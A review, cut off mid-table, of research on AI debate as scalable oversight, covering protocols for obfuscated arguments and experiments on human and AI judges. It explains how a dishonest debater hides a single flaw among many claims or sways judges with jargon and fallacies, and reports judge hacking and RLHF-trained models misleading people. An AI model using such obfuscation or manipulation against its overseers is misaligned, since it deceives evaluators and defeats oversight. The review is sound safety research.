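Complexity theory gives a measure of how much an opponent adds. A single expert can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a program instead of a human.

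It is less clear whether a person can act as the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one inference. The inference may concern "free functors", which the judge has never heard of, but the judge may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Alice cannot then move on to another page, because she said this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example. A debater might include a step that only looks logical, and they think only experiments can show how often judges would miss it.

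### Why debaters need cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues divided later debates into rounds because debaters gave evasive answers in the first physics debates. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and objects to the other side's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

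Narrower rounds gave dishonest debaters more room for ambiguity. In one example, a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by saying two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the count of two is correct, but the debater has counted 5 twice in its total. If the range excludes 5, the count of two is wrong, because only 7 qualifies. As with the iceberg, the debater can switch to whichever meaning makes the part under attack correct.

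Cross-examination, as Barnes and colleagues call it, removes this escape by letting the honest debater put the question to an earlier copy of the opponent and show the judge the answer. In the example, the copy's answer is that the range starts above 5, so the honest debater attacks the claim about two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up none of the judge's time.

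In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. Some calculations pass through intermediate states too big to describe to the judge. A dishonest debater can describe such a state vaguely and later claim it was whatever suits the argument. With cross-examination, the honest side can ask several copies of the dishonest debater about the same detail, and they will contradict each other unless the debater settled the whole state in advance. Barnes and colleagues worried that this could make training unstable, because it rewards debaters for coordinating with some copies of themselves while staying unpredictable to others.

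### When the opponent cannot say where the flaw is

So far the honest debater has always known which part of the argument to attack. Beth Barnes did not know this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water would travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further, and she could not find the mistake in that argument.

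*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often construct such arguments on purpose. The simplest construction it gives uses only logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think is 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which together imply F.

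A statement of the form "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. Exactly one claim is false, and neither expert knows which.

The expert can defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks another 50% statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, it picks a statement C and makes two similar claims. There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false.

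| What is true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each further split doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. At a depth of ten there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 20 at random finds the false one about 2% of the time.

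If all 20 checks find no error, the judge has learned almost nothing. A sound argument always passes and this flawed one passes 98% of the time, so a clean result would raise a 50% probability that the argument is sound to only 50.5%. The judge learns much more from checking an argument that could only be wrong if it contained many errors. If a wrong argument had to contain at least one false claim in ten, 20 random checks would miss every error at most 12% of the time, and a clean result would raise the 50% to at least 89%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may only be able to trust arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

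Outside formal logic, the expert needs subclaims that sound relevant. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the expert picks a subclaim that is probably true if the expert's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the expert is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, including the iceberg question. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, so the evidence comes mostly from the team that wrote the arguments.

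Honest arguments can look much the same to a judge as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims before the halfway point. On the individual claims a judge would have to decide, the biggest gap between the two sides was about 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest expert.

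### The example of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest expert says that it is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger. The honest expert knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which, each time a claim is split into smaller ranges, would amount to factoring the number.

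The honest expert argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the quick test is reliable. The dishonest expert can reply that one of these two steps must be wrong, although it can't say which. Both experts now have a two-step argument and an opponent who vaguely objects to it.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that this example is weaker than it looks, because the arguments are easy to tell apart. The honest expert can explain that checking the proof of a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. A commenter also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument.

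The physics arguments are harder to dismiss, because an expert who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach is wrong without being able to explain why to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down a step-by-step argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

### Who should win by default

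The judge still needs a rule for when an opponent says the argument is wrong but cannot say where. In 2019 Barnes and colleagues had judges assume an argument was right unless the opponent could show a flaw. Under that rule, an obfuscating expert who uses the 1,024 claims wins 98% of the time against 20 random checks, and can raise that rate by adding more rounds.

The judge could instead reject any argument that the opponent calls suspicious. That would stop obfuscated arguments, but an opponent of a true claim could also say "there is a mistake somewhere" without reading the argument. Every long honest argument would lose, and opponents would have no reason to look for real mistakes. Calling a draw is no better, since an expert who deserved to lose for obfuscating would still get half the credit.

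As a compromise for questions that are too hard to settle, Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. For example, a debater may say that a board game will last too long for anyone to prove who wins within 100 moves, and can prove this by playing on and surviving for 100 moves. An opponent who suspects a hidden flaw would similarly have to show that the flaw could exist without anyone being able to find it. In Barnes and Christiano's hard cases, the honest side cannot show the judge whether this is possible either.

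### Writing out the whole argument

The judge can avoid this choice by requiring the first expert to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how the judge can then do very little work. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. If the opponent cannot name a faulty step, the first expert wins. This default is safe because an honest opponent can go through all the steps, predict what the judge would say about each, and find any faulty one.

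If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In one of the paper's examples, a long contract where a misplaced comma can cost millions, a person would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences. The method also allows for inconsistent judges. The expert then states how likely a person is to say yes to each step, and the opponent can challenge that probability.

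An argument can be too long for any expert to write out in full. The logical construction has more than a trillion claims at a depth of 40. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same research, explains that an AI model may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version made only of steps that people can judge might be as long as the training data. The expert could save work by expanding only the steps that the opponent disputes, but then the opponent has to know which steps to dispute, so obfuscation works again.

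The post also considers a way to catch a bluffing expert. In the RSA example, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of the expert about the product. The opponent knows the factors, so it can expose a copy that claims to have ruled them out. But for some kinds of problem, the opponent has no way to produce a typical question together with its answer. A commenter objected that the copy could also say "I don't know". The reply conceded that the researchers did not know how to make this method work in general.

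### Making the prover find the error

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the first expert, called the prover, has to find something wrong with those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), revised in July 2026, gives the current version.

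A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how the answers depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim is the next one to split.
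4. In the last round the subclaim is small enough for the judge to decide.

In each round, the prover names the direction of the estimator's error. The prover earns points in proportion to the error if it is right and loses points if it is wrong. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. In the last round, the error is the difference between the estimate and the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims.

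In the logical construction, the estimator assigns probability 0 to the false claim F. It assigns 50% each to A and A ⇒ F, with exactly one of them true. This is consistent because F would need both. If the prover picks A and splits it, the estimator assigns 75% to each of the two new subclaims. After ten splits, it assigns 99.9% to whichever claim is left, and the judge will find that claim true 99.9% of the time.

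The prover doesn't know which of the 1,024 claims is false, so it cannot tell whether any estimate is too high or too low, and on average it gains nothing. When the opponent had to find the flaw, a prover with the same ignorance would almost always have won the debate.

### Why some true arguments lose

The change makes things harder for honest provers. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,024 subclaims, all true and all necessary, and a dishonest estimator says the claim is false. To stay consistent, it says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each subclaim a 99.9% probability of being true instead of 100%. The prover can correctly say that any of these estimates is too low, but it earns almost nothing for correcting an error of 0.1 percentage points, so the estimator can deny a true claim with almost no penalty.

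An honest estimator would give the same probabilities if one of the subclaims really were false and nobody knew which. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so the prover loses in both.

To exclude such arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, and that the errors can occur together in any pattern. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

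$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If the conclusion needs all of *n* subclaims, ρ is *n*. In the example with 1,024 subclaims, errors of 1/1,024 each can together overturn the conclusion with certainty. This is less of a problem for short arguments. The argument that the melting ice cube leaves the water level unchanged depends on every step, but ρ is small because there are only a few.

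Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be stable even when they are long. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim is false only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. An estimator that denies the claim outright must therefore give those 66 studies an average probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%, of being wrong, and the prover scores highly for correcting that. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies found that the drug works, one error would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50.

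An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The old definition used conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The new one limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability (its probability on its own).

The two can differ greatly when errors occur together. If each of the 66 studies independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, 17 of them would almost never be wrong at once. But if they shared a faulty method and tended to fail together, the majority could be wrong up to 3.9% of the time, even with the same 1% chance for each study.

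### What the theorem guarantees

A protocol is complete if an honest expert can win with a true claim, and sound if a dishonest expert cannot win with a false one. In prover-estimator debate, both are statements about average scores. Suppose the debate has *d* rounds, and an honest prover has a ρ-stable way of splitting the claim and knows the answer to every subclaim. Completeness means that it earns an average of at least

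$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that for every prover there is some estimator, with computing power comparable to the prover's, that limits the prover's average score to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η can be as small as the designers like if the estimator uses more computing power. A prover that gives the right answer 60% of the time therefore averages little more than 60% of what a reliably honest one earns.

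Soundness does not require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety", because an unstable argument loses on average whether its conclusion is true or false. Unstable arguments therefore lead the judge to reject true claims, not to accept false ones. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, so training should reward it for finding one.

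But the reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover can be sure of only 1/4,096 of a point on average, while the last round alone can be worth up to a whole point to either side. Trainers would need to run many debates to detect this reward.

### Asking how many errors it would take

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The expert splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the expert loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

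Suppose the rules set a limit of ρ = 4. An expert who says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim loses immediately, while one who says that 66 do passes the test. But if most of the papers don't support the claim, the second expert is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a paper picked at random from those 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of being one the expert got wrong.

With the same limit and five levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim. About 3,000 debates would expose it 95% of the time. Running that many debates is a lot of work, but checking every branch of a five-level argument with 99 subclaims at each split would take more than nine billion checks.

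The opponent only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. It doesn't have to know where the flaw is, or even whether any particular subclaim is true. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other side does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts one at a time. Such a protocol needs roughly ρᵈ verdicts to find a flaw reliably. If every argument for a true claim is long and delicate, no protocol of this kind lets the judge verify the claim.

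*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover proofs, which need no opponent, to calculations that depend on human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, its methods apply when a few wrong verdicts would not change the result, or when the verdicts follow a suitable algebraic pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean to check mathematical subclaims, where one error can invalidate the whole argument, and debating only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

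### What the theorems assume

These theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth for the smallest questions. If people systematically get some kind of small question wrong, an expert can steer the debate towards it and win with a false answer. Irving and colleagues had already worried that judges might reject a sound step because they disliked its conclusion. The theorems also assume that everyone can tell whether the subclaims, if true, would settle the original claim. In the physics debates, dishonest experts often exploited uncertainty about whether they would.

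The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim that could come up, which rules out experts who are right for reasons they cannot break into steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build one, but nobody can run the procedure because each step requires the true answers. Their bound on the estimator's computing power also grows very fast with the number of subclaims per split, and with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion.

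Developers would therefore have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent. The first attempt to train language models under the protocol failed.

We also don't know how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a small ρ wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful, and believed that many important decisions had no supporting argument small or robust enough to check.

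## How well judges score debates

The theorems about debate assume a judge who gets the smallest questions right. Experiments instead measure how often a person or an AI model reaches the right verdict after reading a debate. In most of the experiments below, nobody had trained the debaters to win.

Early studies of debate mostly tested judges who lacked information. As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 did find gains, but their debaters could read a story that the judge could not. When Kenton and colleagues tried tasks with nothing hidden in 2024, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves. The earlier gains may not carry over to opaque arguments, because a debater can quote facts from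 a story the judge has not read, but a judge facing an opaque argument already has all of it and still cannot check it.

### Changing a mistaken mind

For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair is about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unworkable.

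Each participant first chose between two general statements about one of the ten topics. For supersonic flight, the choice was whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The team used these answers to get roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, dropping some responses at random where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements on their topic, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Comparing the two specific answers separates the debate's effect from earlier knowledge and shows how often debates mislead people who started out right.

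Of 92 judges, 38 chose the true statement before the debate (41.3%) and 53 did so afterwards (57.6%). Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%). Guessing again at random could have raised the score a little, because the group started below chance, but it would have made right and wrong judges switch equally often.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant that the team had told to defend either the true or the false statement. Sixteen switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debates. These judges would have done just as well by keeping their initial answers. By a rough calculation from the counts, debate improved accuracy by 19 percentage points more than consultancy did,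 with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36. Debate probably helped more, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also sorted judges by their prior beliefs, and used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose less familiar topics, and their human judges gained more, though from a lower starting point.

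The design has limits. The team wrote the statements itself, and no expert in the subjects verified them. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than tossing a coin. The questions are also hard only because the facts are unfamiliar. Someone who remembers Concorde can pick the right statement without following any difficult reasoning, so this experiment is more like the ones with hidden stories than the physics debates about melting ice.

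### AI judges who should have kept their prior

AI models answered most of the questions correctly before reading a debate. The table shows how often they and the human judges were right before and after reading one.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
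| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, a small open model, would have done far better by ignoring the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, with a reliable drop from 84.4% to 76.6%. A persuasive opponent can lower a judge's accuracy more when the judge is usually right than when it is guessing. All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the table is better evidence about weak AI judges than about AI judges in general.

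To study AI judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold a false general belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that keeps the false belief may be playing its assigned role rather than failing to recognize a strong argument.

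### Criticism as testimony or as a claim to check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. A strong AI model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

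In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points over consultancy. The improvement came mostly from fewer false acceptances. The share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. False acceptances do more harm when the verdicts are used as training rewards, because they reinforce the model's mistakes.

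The researchers' headline figures are larger, at 14 to 16 points. They come from macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. A commenter on the team's follow-up post worried that macro-F1 overstates debate's benefit, since judges reject more solutions when they hear a critic. The team replied with the accuracy figures and a further check that a judge giving random verdicts would fail, and debate still did better in the same pairings.

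Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated criticism as a claim to verify instead of testimony. For example, if a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, a judge that verifies the claim works out what the program does with that input, rather than noting that the experts disagree and deciding whom to believe.

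Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, the rate was at least 88% with full consultancy and above 90% with full debate. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge (gpt-oss-20B) checked 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer and 31% of the time when it also heard a critic. Hearing a critic seems to have made it do less of its own checking. But neither of the two conditions held in either unsuccessful pairing, so these five pairings cannot show whether a judge needs both.

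The successful judges may also have deferred more than their transcripts suggest. The follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports judges' recall, the share of cases they identify correctly. For one of the successful judges, it was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect "rubber stamping", though some of the drop is expected because a critic makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Still, the successful judges' scores were within 3 points of their critics' scores, close to the exact match that simple copying would produce. Showing the judge the critic's verdict without the reasons would help to separate the effect of deference from that of problem difficulty.

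### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also removed every speech after the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, this changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts and left the benefit intact. The first message already contains whatever the critic found, such as an input that makes the program fail. A judge who checks that input can settle the matter at once, whatever the proposer replies, and two more speeches give a judge who won't check it little reason to start.

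The benefit does not seem to come from extra text or computing either. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap. Two consultants give the judge more arguments, but neither has to test the other's solution.

This result depends on the critic being able to point to the error. In an obfuscated argument, the critic would at first say only that something is wrong somewhere, and would need later rounds to narrow it down. A reply may also matter more when debaters learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that letting the first debater answer the critic helped when they trained debaters against a deliberately weakened judge.

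The follow-up post adds maths problems, where a one-sided defence clearly made the judge worse. The gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 when it also read the proposer's defence (consultancy), and 0.75 with a full debate. Debate beat consultancy only because the defence had lowered the judge's score. If no critic is available, a weak judge may do better without reading the expert's defence of the answer.

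### Following experts until they agree

If much of debate's benefit comes from deferring to a better expert, the judge could try to defer more directly. Jiang (not the Jiang cited for *BadScientist*), Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions. Two strong models had given different answers to each question, one of which was right. Weak AI judges then chose an answer with various kinds of help.

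| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate between the two experts | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from each expert | 57.0% |
| Experts discuss and may change their minds | 62.1% |
| Always following the better expert | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two experts' answers at random would be right 50% of the time, so on average these judges learned the plausible answers from debate but not which one to believe. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 69% depending on the models and the questions. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than discussion.

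When the experts discussed the question, they reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers tallied. The judge was deferring to the experts' consensus, so the result depended almost entirely on them. This deference is reasonable if both experts want the right answer, as Jiang and colleagues assume. But an obfuscating expert could talk an honest one into a mistake, and the judge would then accept it with no sign of a dispute.

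Following the better expert beat every other method, but the judge would have to know which expert was better, for instance from a track record.

### Judges and rhetoric

Debaters can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AI models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The 369 human judges read only the debate.

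In most debates, one side used one of four manipulations. It added professional-sounding jargon, wrote at unnecessary length, relied on a logical fallacy, or kept returning to the facts in its opening speech so that they framed everything else. The team assigned each manipulation to the truthful side in half of the debates where it appeared and to the other side in the rest.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the speaker who used the manipulation, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four manipulations range from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only about 75 people judged each one, and none is statistically reliable on its own. The estimate for jargon is 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8.

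The researchers had also selected for strong manipulations by showing each debate to six AI models and regenerating it until at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary jargon, but they may be a fair estimate for an obfuscating expert, who could run the same selection before submitting an argument.

Even without manipulation, only about 51% of the 72 people who read a plain debate found the culprit, which is no better than chance. Judges were right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but each story kept the same order throughout, so the two stories in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier.

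Of the 242 people who explained their choice in writing, only nine relied mainly on a contradiction or inconsistency. All nine were right, but they had all read the story that judges found easiest, which may explain their accuracy. The most common reason was that a suspect had the opportunity to commit the crime. Fifty-six people relied on physical evidence, and 77% of them were right, compared with 46% of the others. This difference was very large for the story about a stolen necklace and slightly reversed for the one about a missing quarterback.

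Afterwards, 88 of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate could say which side was more biased. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, yet they were no more accurate (52% against 51%). Truthful and untruthful debaters used the manipulations equally often, so penalizing manipulation could not improve accuracy. Similarly, penalizing jargon improves verdicts only if obfuscating experts use it more than honest ones do. The voting figures may exaggerate how well judges resisted manipulation, because some may have called a side biased after deciding against it.

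### Juries

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues grouped judges after the fact into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. When the groups voted by simple majority, 43.1% were right before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

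Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed result. Nine such judges would reach about 71%. Weighting by confidence may have added a little more, but with 72 groups the difference could easily be chance.

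Human judges did not become more accurate after discussing the debate in groups. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Conformity could be a worse problem among AI judges. On panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their vote 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their vote 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges who were right changed their vote more often than those who were wrong. Panels of seven copies were not reliably better than panels of three, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

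Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges on these panels different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason they did better.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found the same rush to agree in a panel of six AI judges, where one round of debate raised the share of unanimous decisions from 55.4% to 95.3%. Anyone who sees only the final vote will overestimate how much independent support the decision has. Recording each judge's verdict before the discussion starts is safer.

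### Letting the judge decline

Most of these experiments force the judge to choose a side, so they provide little evidence about abstaining. Carro and colleagues provide indirect evidence by testing how accuracy changes when they discard low-confidence verdicts. Of all the human verdicts, 61.3% were right. Of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up just 28% of the total. The discarded verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time.

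Under the referral rule in the worked example, a judge who can refer a question at a loss of 0.2 should accept a verdict only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Even the confident verdicts fall short of that, so the judge should refer every question. At a loss of 0.3, the judge should keep the confident 28% of verdicts and refer the other questions.

Confidence was no guide to accuracy in the detective debates, where fewer than half of the judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. Anyone who wants to use confidence to decide when to abstain first needs to test it on the same kind of question with the same kind of judge.

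A few studies let the judge decline to pick a winner. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) defines an AI adjudicator that can rule a challenge "unresolved". Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw in preliminary training runs, but the results were no better than without a critic.

AI judges sometimes abstain by accident because they give a verdict that a program cannot read. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, most of these failures came from one judge. Of the cases the researchers lost this way, 31% had a close first vote, compared with 4% of the cases they kept. Dropping unreadable verdicts therefore removes a disproportionate share of the hard questions and makes a panel look more united than it is.

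Experiments that vary what judges are told to do with an argument they cannot follow also seem to be rare. Elasky and colleagues came close when they reran one pairing with simpler instructions for the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy on programming problems fell by half, from 14 points of macro-F1 to 7, because the judge became better at assessing a lone consultant. If general wording matters that much, a specific rule for arguments the judge cannot follow could matter too. Researchers could test this by giving the same debates to four groups of judges, each told to follow a different one of the four policies.

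## What scoring teaches an expert trained on it

A simple training loop shows how a judge's scores influence a model's later answers. Suppose a model answers the ice cube question many times. It says that the water level stays the same in 62.5% of its answers and that it rises in the other 37.5%. A judge scores every answer from 0 to 1, and training then makes answers that scored above average more common. A simplified rule for each update is

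$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times (1 + \text{its score} - \text{average score}).$$

The model then answers again with the new shares, the judge scores again, and the loop repeats.

### What each kind of mistake teaches

Suppose the judge gives "stays the same" 0.6 on average and "rises", the wrong answer, 0.7 because its argument is easier to follow. The average score is about 0.64, so one update increases the share of "rises" from 37.5% to 39.8%. After 50 updates, about 99% of the answers are wrong, but the average score has risen to 0.70, so a developer who looks only at scores will think that training is going well. False acceptance leads to judge hacking in this way even if the model never tries to fool anyone.

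False rejection can do less harm. Suppose a harsher judge gives "stays the same" 0.3 and "rises" 0.1. It turns down most right answers, but they still score better than wrong ones, so one update increases the share of right answers from 62.5% to 67.2%. False rejection does harm when the judge rejects some right answers more than others. If the judge turns down every answer that contains an equation, the model learns to leave out equations, and it learns to give wrong answers when the only right ones it can give contain equations.

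Training multiplies how often a model gives an answer, so it cannot spread an answer the model never gives. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that some AI judges mark a lone "{" as a correct solution. A model learns this trick only if it sometimes produces a lone "{" and the judge rewards it. Developers can find a judge's weaknesses by giving it nonsense answers, but to predict which ones a model will exploit, they also need to sample the model's own answers.

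### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects human judges. They trained one model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs. The story answers got their scores from a model trained to imitate human ratings, either of similar answers or of chatbots in general. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs by hand also tended to run a few simple tests.

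Thirty-five people hired online then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the expert's answers after it was trained, though the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training scores | False acceptance before training | After training |
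|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
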